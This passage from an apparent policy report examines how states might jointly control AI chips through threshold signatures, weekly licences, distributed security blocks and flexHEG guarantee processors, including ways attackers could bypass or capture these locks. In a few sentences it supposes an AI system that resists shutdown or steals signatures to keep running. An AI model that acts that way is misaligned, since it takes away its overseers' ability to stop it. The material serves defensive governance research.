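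Coercion can reduce the number of independent holders without anyone stealing a key. Suppose nine states share a power under a 5-of-9 rule, and four of them depend on a fifth for their defence. The fifth state might obtain all five signatures by pressuring its allies. Allies do refuse each other, so this is not as bad as one state holding five keys. But when designers choose a threshold, they should consider how few governments an attacker would have to control or pressure, as well as how many signatures the rule requires. They should do the same for blocking, since under unanimity a powerful state can stop any action by pressuring the weakest signatory.

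A small state might also let another party sign on its behalf for convenience, as Axie DAO did. If it lacks the staff to answer requests at night, it might let an ally operate its signing computer, or it might authorize the ally to sign for it during a crisis. The permission could easily outlast the crisis. A treaty could require all such permissions to be public and to expire automatically, though one might then expire just when the state needs it.

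Shared suppliers are a risk even among states that distrust each other. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. The two agencies had rigged many of the machines so that their codes were easy to break. Buying from a neutral country did not protect governments that had done so to avoid depending on a great power. If all the parties to an AI treaty used one company's signing devices, that company, or a spy service that controlled it, could fake the parties' agreement.

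If states used devices from different suppliers, a flaw in one device would expose only the states that used it. But the suppliers would have to make their devices work together, and governments would have more equipment to inspect. The protection also depends on the suppliers being separate, which is hard to establish when several brands contain the same chip or software library.

An update to the chips' software is probably the hardest thing for a government to check. A minister can understand a request to shut down a named data centre but cannot judge a file containing millions of digits. Bybit's signers at least knew what a normal transfer looked like. A harmful change to a chip's rules could be a few lines in a large update that also fixes real faults.

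To check such an update, each state would need the source code, the version that programmers can read. Its engineers could build the file from this code themselves and confirm that its fingerprint matched that of the file they were asked to sign. This would catch a file that did not match the source code, but not a harmful change in the source code itself. To find such a change, the engineers would have to read the changes and test the update on real chips, and they could still miss one that was well hidden.

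Few governments have people who can do this work quickly. The others might rely on an ally's experts, so several signatures could depend on one examination. Paying for a separate team in each state would make the signatures more meaningful, but the chips could not be updated until all the required teams had finished, even when attackers were already using the flaw that the update was meant to fix.

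## AI chips that stop without a fresh licence

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that stop, or slow drastically, unless they receive a fresh licence, and some want several parties to sign it. If the licence only allowed the chips to run for another week, a government could check it much more easily than a software update, which it can hardly read and has to sign on trust.

### From shared passwords to votes on training runs

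In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger proposed a plan for mutual control between rival institutes, which they called "shareable execution control". They hoped it would reassure an institute that feared the risks its rival might take. In the simplest version, a program runs only after several users have entered their passwords. Partners who fear hackers could each keep a physical part of the system instead.

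Critch and Krueger thought that shutting down some AI systems should require every overseer's consent, while any one overseer should be able to shut down other systems, but they did not settle on a threshold. They also worried that an AI system might learn that a committee had considered shutting it down and decided not to, and then make a later shutdown harder. Chips that stop by default reduce this problem if one refusal is enough to stop them, because a worried signer can act alone by not signing. If two signers must refuse, they have to discuss it first.

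By 2024 researchers were applying the idea of split control to chips and governments. Sastry and colleagues proposed votes and vetoes over large training runs. Under a proposal from Petrie and colleagues, all or most of a group of governments must approve a chip's operating licence. Ansari groups this proposal with Belfield's and the one from Sastry and colleagues.

People who hold a veto over a training run need to know the developer's plans to use it well, and those plans are often trade secrets. The signers of a weekly licence don't need to know what the chips are doing, but they can't stop a dangerous training run without also stopping a hospital's software on the same kind of chip.

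### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a single circuit checked a chip's licence, an attacker would only have to disable that circuit. James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. All the blocks follow the same steps:

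1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its task.
2. The block generates a random number 128 binary digits long and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
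5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working again.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie estimates that the chance of a new number matching one of 36 trillion earlier licences is about one in ten trillion trillion. He assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences a day for each block over five years. That gives 3.65 trillion licences, not 36 trillion, so the chance is about ten times smaller than he estimates.

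To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the tasks they control. That would mean succeeding thousands of times on every chip, whereas an attacker of a computer system usually needs to succeed only once. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, so a laboratory that unlocked one chip would not defeat the design.

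The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip. This figure is a share of transistors, not of area, and it leaves out the circuits that carry licences to the blocks. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors would barely be enough once each block has defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But even if each block needed four times as many, the blocks would use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

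Owners may be more concerned about the random numbers leaving the chip. Petrie estimates that the chip sends out about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly right for a thousand blocks, but ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes. An owner who keeps a data centre off the internet to protect its secrets could not easily tell whether these numbers were random or were encrypted stolen data.

Petrie leaves joint approval to future work, but his main design would allow it. The blocks would accept a threshold signature without modification. A manufacturer could also split the blocks into thirds and give each third a different body's public key. The chip would then work properly only if all three bodies had signed. This would enforce a 3-of-3 rule without threshold cryptography, but it could not enforce a 2-of-3 rule.

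### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a worldwide version in *d/acc* (2025). He would first try making people legally liable for harm their AI causes, and would turn to hardware only if he thought that was too weak. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if an AI close to superintelligence starts acting in ways that risk catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of work done without urgency.

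In his example, manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies each provide a signature every week. At least one of the bodies has no military ties. The same signatures work on every device, so the bodies cannot keep one data centre running without allowing all the others to run.

Buterin made the scheme all-or-nothing mainly because he thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe and that governments normally exempt their own from safety rules. If a shutdown depended on legal orders, officials could grant one exemption after another. He also prefers limits that apply equally to everyone over export controls, which assume that only one's own side can be trusted.

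He gives other reasons for controlling hardware this way. Developers would lose little until a crisis came, and inspectors could check machines at random. Having to go online every week would also annoy people enough that they would resist extending the scheme to consumer devices.

The scheme is all-or-nothing only if the signatures become public. Otherwise the three bodies could secretly give the signatures to one army, whose machines would keep running while everyone else's stopped. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

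To cut computing power by 90%, the lock must be on chips that provide at least 90% of it. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If the world's stock kept growing at that rate, every new chip had the lock, and nobody retired an old one, the unlocked share would halve every ten months. The lock would then cover 90% of computing power after about 33 months and 99% after about 66. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, and he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. By the time the lock covered 99% of computing power, a laptop might therefore match a supercomputer from the year the first locked chips went on sale.

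### What one body could do alone

Buterin's 3-of-3 rule requires all three bodies to sign to keep the chips running, so any one of them can stop all the chips. The table compares this rule with others, using the opening section's invented 10% chance that an attacker captures any given body within a year. It also assumes that each body fails to sign one week in a thousand, because an organization with a week to sign should be more reliable than an official needed on a particular day.

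| Chance within a year | One body | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gains the power to keep the chips running | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| An attacker gains the power to stop them | 10% | 2.8% | 27% |
| A missed signature stops them at least once | 5.1% | 0.02% | 14% |

Buterin's rule does best in the first row. An AI system trying to keep running during a crisis would have to steal or otherwise obtain signatures from three organizations, and the Hugging Face breach shows that AI agents can break into at least some organizations. One organization could also stop the chips if it saw a danger that the other two did not take seriously.

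But a body could also threaten to refuse every week unless it gets money or political concessions. The all-or-nothing design discourages this, since the body's own supporters would lose the use of their chips too. That is less of a deterrent for a government that influences one of the bodies but has few AI chips.

Changing the rule to 2-of-3 would make blackmail and accidents less likely, but it could remove the civilian veto. If two of the three bodies had military ties, they could keep the chips running over the third's objection. One solution is to require the civilian body's signature plus one from either of the other two. By the table's figures, an attacker would then have a 1.9% chance of being able to keep the chips running and a 10.9% chance of being able to stop them. Another is to make two of the three bodies civilian, so that any two signers include at least one of them. That would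 keep the advantages of 2-of-3, if governments can agree on two such bodies.

Stopping the chips for a year under 3-of-3 would also require one body to refuse 52 weekly licences in a row while companies and governments pressed it to sign. Weekly licences would be slow in an emergency too. If a body decided to refuse just after signing, the chips would still run for almost a week, which is too long if an AI system is already attacking other companies' servers.

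### One licence for all chips or one for each

Petrie's licences are the opposite of Buterin's, because each is valid for only one random number from one block. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a simpler version in which each licence contains one chip's permanent identity number and a serial number that lets the chip reject old licences.

If each chip needs its own licence, the issuer can stop a smuggled chip and leave the rest running. Buterin's scheme could not do this, because a smuggler could use the same public signatures as everyone else. But the issuer could also use this power against a disfavoured company. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had to send Anthropic a letter, which others could read and challenge, whereas a licence issuer could stop issuing licences for the company's chips and blame a technical fault. Regular requests for licences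 could also reveal how much computing each owner does.

Joint approval is harder to do properly with individual licences because there are so many of them. On Petrie's inputs, an issuer would sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Even one licence per chip, instead of per block, would mean two million a day. Officials could not examine that many, so computers would approve almost all of them automatically, and a thief who could send convincing requests might get three signatures as easily as one. By contrast, each of Buterin's bodies would sign only 52 times a year, so people could meet to do it, as the root key's volunteers do four times a year.

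A universal licence creates a problem that Petrie's random numbers avoid. If the same signature has to work on every chip, each chip needs another way to check that the signature is new. Suppose a chip accepts weekly signatures in order and does a week's work for each. An owner could keep the chip in a warehouse for a year, save that year's signatures, and use them to run it for a year after the bodies stopped signing. To prevent this, the chip would need a clock that kept running without mains power and that the owner could not turn back.

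Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips as a possible compromise. He wants to limit the damage if a key is stolen, but the issuers could also stop one batch without stopping the others. If all the chips in a batch went to the same country, however, the issuers could switch off chips in that country alone.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, when the company was under pressure from two governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that US lawmakers had introduced a chip-tracking bill in May that left open the possibility of remote kill switches. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good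 secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security, he says, uses several layers of defence so that no single flaw can shut down a system, but a kill switch would create such a flaw and users could not remove it. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also points out that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where an unexpected stop could be dangerous.

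Supporters of licensing can answer some of these objections. Reber mostly objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but a licensing scheme could be public, and manufacturers could publish the lock's design. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, although those chips still work without one. Petrie's design does not depend on a single circuit, and joint approval removes the dependence on a single signer. Buterin's exclusion of consumer hardware would presumably spare many small devices, but not a hospital that relied on a data centre.

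However, these answers do not remove the single point of failure. Thousands of blocks make it harder to unlock a chip without permission, but they don't protect the chip from being stopped. If a design flaw made the blocks reject valid licences, every chip of that design could stop. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use, and relies on the methods manufacturers already use to test other circuits. Nvidia's warning about shared failures is sound, though the company also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

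Critch and Krueger saw the same danger as a reason not to build AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. Hospitals and power companies could keep backup systems that need no licence. This would reduce the harm from an accidental shutdown and weaken any threat to stop the chips.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

Someone who stole the signing keys could keep the chips running, and someone who destroyed every copy could stop them permanently. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to use a key together, storing keys in tamper-resistant devices, and keeping encrypted backups in different parts of the world. But under a 3-of-3 rule, where all three bodies must use their keys, a saboteur could stop the chips by destroying just one body's key and its backups.

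A saboteur could also cut the communications that deliver the licences. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days and planning to deliver new ones by satellite or on storage devices. Longer licences give engineers more time to restore a connection, but they delay a deliberate shutdown by the same amount.

A chip's owner might attack the lock itself. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules to look mainly for software flaws, while better-funded groups might measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. A national laboratory could alter a chip's circuits with a beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers a flaw inserted by a state during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because every chip would have it. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips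 to look for changes.

Ansari thinks that against states, it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. That standard may be too low for an off-switch, because inspectors might find the tampering only after the owner has trained a dangerous model.

### What engineers and lawmakers have done so far

Ansari's review of April 2026 places hardware off-switches among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rates multiparty control of training runs one level lower, as speculative. Cryptographers already know how to produce joint signatures, and Ansari's open questions are mostly about how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay their approval would add.

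The delay should be manageable for training runs. Waiting a day for approval matters little if the run lasts for months, but large runs can crash and restart, so one approval would have to cover restarts of the same work. Choosing the signatories is a harder, political problem, because the United States and China would have to agree on three international bodies that they both trust to stop their data centres.

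Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If the companies had started when Ansari's review appeared, they would finish deployment between late 2031 and 2034.

The US Congress is closer to requiring chip tracking than off-switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, but press accounts differ on what it would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a release from another House committee, describes the bill as requiring location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it would not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security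 practices could count towards compliance. Both accounts could be right if companies could verify a chip's location without adding a tracker to it.

By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence authorization act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the measures under consideration included location trackers on some chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the final defence package that day. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

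The bill would not divide control of the chips. In the version ZDNet Korea describes, the Commerce Secretary would write the reporting rules and could waive some of them to protect American competitiveness. The Secretary would have to consult other parts of the government before granting a waiver, but, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, those consulted could not block the decision.

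## AI chips whose rules change only when states sign together

An operating licence can only let a chip run or make it stop. James Petrie and colleagues have also proposed chips that would check what they are computing, block anything that agreed rules forbid, and accept new rules only when several states have signed them. They call the idea flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, had the original idea. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) expresses the hope that governments could do without chip registers or human inspections, because the chips would enforce whatever rules states had jointly approved. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) added that owners must be able to trust the device not to spy on them.

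### How a chip would enforce a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to an AI chip. A small computer called the guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone cuts into it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the device's secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

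Suppose the rules limit how much computation anyone can use to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the work its chip has done and attaches a signed record to any results it sends to another chip. The next processor adds its chip's work to the record and halts the training if the total reaches the limit. A developer could also use these records to prove that a model was under the limit without revealing the exact amount of computation.

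Other rules could require safety tests during training, or stop a powerful model from leaving the protected devices. But the processor can check only the computation, not what people do with the result. If a model is searching software for security flaws, the processor can't detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

States would change the rules by signing new software for the guarantee processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each device check for a required number (k) of separate signatures instead of one joint signature.

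An update can also change the list of signers or the number required. Without a safeguard, a group large enough to pass one update could use it to expel everyone else. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for changes to the whole system than for adjusting a number within a set range.

### Signing, expiry and extension

An appendix to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, works out how states might share the power to change the rules. Its basic arrangement has three provisions:

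- Every approver must sign a rule change. The approvers would be a small set of major states or blocs.
- Each update expires, for example after three months. The chips then lock unless their owner has installed a newer one.
- If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Unanimity protects each approver from rules it has not accepted. It also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how strict the rules are, since any stricter rule needs its signature. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but a larger group takes longer to agree and is more likely to include a member who tolerates high risks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them some influence without a veto for each.

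Because the rules expire, chip owners can't avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. But if nobody could extend the old rules, any approver could lock every chip within three months by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions in return for its signature.

The power to extend reduces this threat but creates an opportunity to cheat. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union are the approvers, and all three sign an update that bans a dangerous kind of training. If one signature is enough to extend the old software, any of them could secretly extend it and keep using it in some of its own data centres, because the chips there could not detect that the ban existed.

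Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this kind of cheating harder but makes it easier to block extensions as leverage. The table's percentages are the chances that an attacker captures enough of the three approvers, assuming the opening section's invented 10% chance of capturing each one.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Approvers needed to extend them secretly | Approvers needed to lock all chips by refusing |
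|---|---|---|
| One | Any one (27%) | All three (0.1%) |
| Two | Any two (2.8%) | Any two (2.8%) |
| Three | All three (0.1%) | Any one (27%) |

Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise, although two approvers could still threaten to let the rules expire unless the third gave in. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if a group used it to get stricter safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

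They also consider two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could report which version of the software they were running, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had really smuggled them to a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates. How to build such a processor is an open question. Each approver would presumably hold its own signing device and so would have the best opportunity to break into it.

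A more drastic option is to allow no extensions and accept that AI development stops unless every major power keeps consenting to it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the chips used for research and development could lock while those that run finished AI systems kept working.

### Votes instead of vetoes

States could instead decide by a k-of-n vote, perhaps with more votes for larger states. A state could then block a rule change alone if it held at least n − k + 1 votes. For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it, because if it had three, the other seven could still pass the change. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one too few. A state that negotiated for that many votes would not have the veto it expected.

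If a state lacked enough votes to block a rule, the others could pass one that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would in practice make them approvers again.

However, the power to overrule one state could stop it from gaining too much power over the rest. States might accept the risk of being overruled if none knew which of them it would be. They would probably find it harder to agree once one of them had a clear lead in AI.

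### Computing that nobody can forbid

Another way to limit the power of the approvers is to guarantee some uses of the chips permanently. When an update expired, a chip would switch to baseline rules instead of locking. These rules could allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips with slow enough connections to the outside. They could also allow particular tasks that authorities had previously signed as safe, so a hospital could keep using an approved model while the approvers were in dispute.

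This would make threats to withhold a signature less frightening, and states might be more willing to accept majority voting. But a major state would still be unlikely to accept an indefinite ban on its most advanced research.

Nobody could force owners to install fixes to the baseline rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chips. Permanently approving a model is also risky, because people may discover a dangerous use for it years later. If one state could approve tasks by itself, it could exempt its own projects from the international rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of flexHEG could include baseline rules.

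Another safeguard is a ratchet, which would allow the rules only to become looser. The simplest way to create one is to abolish expiry, since owners would then install an update only if it gave them more freedom. No future majority could impose abusive rules on existing chips, but nobody could tighten the rules in response to a new danger or make owners fix a security flaw.

A ratchet therefore makes more sense if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious AI incident, states might produce chips that block all large computations, then permit specific kinds one at a time. But better training methods could eventually make computations below the original size limit dangerous, and the states could not lower that limit on existing chips.

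### Licences that any one state can sign

Guarantee processors could also require operating licences for individual chips. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could accept a licence signed by any one of several major states. All those states would then have to agree before a user was cut off.

Suppose there are five such states, and the United States refuses to renew a French hospital's licence. The hospital can still renew it with a signature from any one of the other four. Under this 1-of-5 rule, the blocking group is all five states, whereas under the weekly universal signatures of the previous section, a single refusal stops every chip. If an attacker had a 10% chance of capturing each state, it would have a 0.001% chance of being able to cut the hospital off, but a 41% chance of being able to keep a dangerous user running.

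The rule would also make licences much less useful against a state that cheats. A government might claim that some chips had gone missing when it had really moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie point out that other states would be more confident if they knew the missing chips would receive no new licences. But if any one state's signature is enough, the government that hid the chips can license them itself. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that nobody has issued a licence than that somebody has.

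### Could rivals trust the same device?

Requiring several states to sign achieves little if one of them has hidden a back door in the processor that checks the signatures. Aarne and Petrie think states might begin with existing security chips and examine them closely. But commercial manufacturers often rush their products to market, and reviewers may miss a weakness that the designers planted. Some people have speculated that the NSA weakened an American encryption standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, in this way.

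States that are more suspicious of each other might insist on designing a new device together. Engineers from each side would have to justify every choice, so a choice that made sense only as a back door would attract attention. Joint design is especially useful for the enclosure, because engineers have weaker methods for proving that a physical barrier is secure than for proving that software is correct.

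If rivals can't work together that closely, two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device. Both processors would do the same checks, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also build separate enclosures and put one inside the other. A country outside both blocs could trust the result as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable if it raised security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

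Duplicate processors work like a dual key inside every device. Both processors must agree, so either bloc could sabotage the device by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. That would stop one faulty processor from locking the device, but two colluding manufacturers could control it.

Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to break. Aarne and Petrie would not use this method for the guarantee processors, because a bloc that designed its rival's processors might hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

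States would also have to check that factories followed the agreed design. Staff from each bloc could watch production, and the finished devices could go to customers at random, so that nobody who had corrupted a batch could be sure of buying it. Inspectors would then test about one device in 1,000 thoroughly. If an attacker slips n compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99.99% for 10,000.

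For ten devices, however, it is only 1%. Those ten could do serious harm, since a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, Aarne and Petrie think. The calculation also assumes that inspectors will recognize a compromised device when they test it. They might save money by taking detailed images of only part of the sample, and miss a back door in the rest.

The enclosure is probably the weakest part. It has to keep intruders out while letting as much as 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break into the best enclosures now available, but don't know how much each break-in would cost. As with the Soviet missiles in Ukraine, the lock would have to hold out against a state that physically possessed the device.

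Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of chips, random inspections, and help from intelligence agencies in finding secret data centres. Their version is more realistic than the 2024 memo's, but it gives up much of the privacy that made the original attractive.

### A broken lock and a veto

Aarne and Petrie's most serious warning is that a state might secretly find a way to break a very large number of devices quickly. It could then free its own chips from the rules and refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer had to follow. If extensions also required its signature, it could refuse to sign them and let its rivals' chips lock. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major states.

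Letting a majority extend the old software would keep the rivals' chips running, but the rules would still bind them. If any four of the five approvers could change the rules, they could do so without the cheating state, but they could also impose a rule on an honest state, which the veto was meant to prevent. States that can make their own chips could produce unrestricted ones, but the cheating state would increase its lead while they did so.

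### Would a state gain by breaking the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to estimate whether such agreements would last. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI, is worth 0 to both sides.

P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect (break the agreement) wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Defecting is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) on average, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

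The paper assumes that winning is worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Neither state should then defect unless doing so would give it more than about a 74% chance of winning, because 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Value of winning, U(W) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | 95% |
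| 2 | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 48% |

Two evenly matched states would each have about a 50% chance of winning an open race. If winning is worth 3, the limit is below 50% in all three columns, so either state would prefer to defect even if it gained no head start. The hopeful conclusion therefore depends heavily on setting the value of winning at 1.5. Aarne and Petrie chose that figure as a compromise between two kinds of state. The value would be close to 1 for states that mostly want to keep what they have, and could be from 2 to 10 for states that always want more territory and resources.

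They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because an uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous and because they also count lesser catastrophes.

A state does worse by defecting when the risk of catastrophe, P(doom), exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. This holds even if the state is certain to win any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. The threshold is one third if U(W) is 1.5 and one half if it is 2. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.

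The model leaves out several things that could make defection more attractive. The paper acknowledges that most states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a nuclear war or be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%. A state with a large lead might also use some of it to slow down and take precautions, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A state that was already ahead might have a good chance of winning even before it cheated, so its rival might have to offer concessions to get it to join.

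Defection in the model is also all or nothing. Real states might refuse one inspection, or quietly study how to break the devices without using what they learned. The model has only two players, so it can't show how an agreement would survive if a third state cheated or several states formed a coalition. Aarne and Petrie expect their main conclusions to hold in a more detailed model, but that seems doubtful if states value winning at 2 or more.

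### Proof of compliance instead of binding rules

The model also gives Aarne and Petrie a reason to lean towards verification agreements, in which the chips would let each state prove what it had done but would not block anything. If one state cheated, the others could stop complying immediately, so the first defector's chance of winning would stay close to 50%. Under binding rules, the other states would first have to find a way to free their own chips from the restrictions, which would give the defector a longer lead.

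An agreement of this kind could collapse suddenly, because every state would already have large numbers of unrestricted chips. Binding rules would be safer if a few hours of forbidden computing could give one state a decisive advantage, but the authors do not currently find that plausible. Their preference for verification also assumes that it can address the risks that led to the agreement, which would be difficult if a danger came from terrorists who did not fear punishment.

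Another advantage of verification is that it gives nobody a new power to change what the chips can do, so states don't have to decide how to divide that power or worry about who might capture it. Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which owners voluntarily lock their chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, and others can confirm that they have done so. Two rivals could make matching commitments and promise to renew them well before they expired, so that each would have some warning if the other failed to renew.

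An undated forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, describes flexHEG as particularly promising but lists unsolved problems with such hardware, including who would issue licences, who would enforce the rules, and what to do about older chips. Dalrymple divided the technical work into six smaller problems and said some were not completely solved.

As with off-switches, older chips would make any agreement slow to take effect. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace other chips in the most advanced AI development only about four to eight years after manufacturers began work. Adapting the network cards that connect existing AI chips would be faster, but an attacker might disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip.

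## Which oversight powers can be divided

Suppose engineers could build chips that obey only several states acting together. Governments would still have to choose which powers to share in this way. The cases so far suggest five questions to ask about each power:

1. Does a device or institution obey only the joint approval? Internet resolvers that check signatures reject a root zone signed with the wrong key, but people who disliked Clipper could use other encryption.
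2. Is the default state tolerable? If a British judge refuses a warrant, a suspect's calls stay private. When UN officers withheld air support in Bosnia, the Serb army kept advancing.
3. How soon must somebody act? An American president may have less than ten minutes to answer a missile attack, while ICANN published its latest root key 21 months before using it.
4. Can anyone reverse a mistake? The IACR reran its election, but nobody can recall a missile.
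5. Can the key holders verify what they approve? Witnesses at a root key ceremony compare fingerprints, whereas Bybit's signers all trusted one false display.

The answers can differ even for the same weapon, as they do for nuclear retaliation and a nuclear first strike.

| Power | Obeys only joint approval? | If nobody approves | Time to act | Reversible? | Can holders verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
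| License a training run | Yes, if developers cannot train in secret | The run waits | Weeks | Refusal yes, approval often no | Partly |
| Renew chip licences | Yes, while the chips' locks hold | Chips stop | Days | Mostly | Easily for one universal licence, hardly for millions |
| Change chip rules | Yes, while the locks hold | Old rules usually stay | Weeks, or hours if attackers are using a flaw | Often | With great difficulty |
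| Halt one model | No | The model keeps running | Minutes to days | Usually | Partly |
| Halt all large-scale computing | No, unless chips need licences | Computing continues | Hours to days | Chips restart, but some harm remains | Poorly |
| Read monitoring data | Yes, if only a joint key decrypts it | Data stays sealed | Days | No | Mostly |
| Appoint or replace key holders | Only if courts or chips reject other appointees | Seats stay empty | Months | Yes, unless the appointees act first | Qualifications yes, loyalty no |

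### Powers that can wait

Licensing a training run is the easiest of these powers to divide, because a delay slows the developer but doesn't interrupt existing services. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield compares advance approval with the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A developer would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines the leading AI countries agreeing that an independent auditor must approve any high-risk run.

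Key holders who approve a training run would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, so they use the amount of computation as a rough guide to the danger. Key holders could reduce this problem by approving the run in stages, with independent tests before each new stage.

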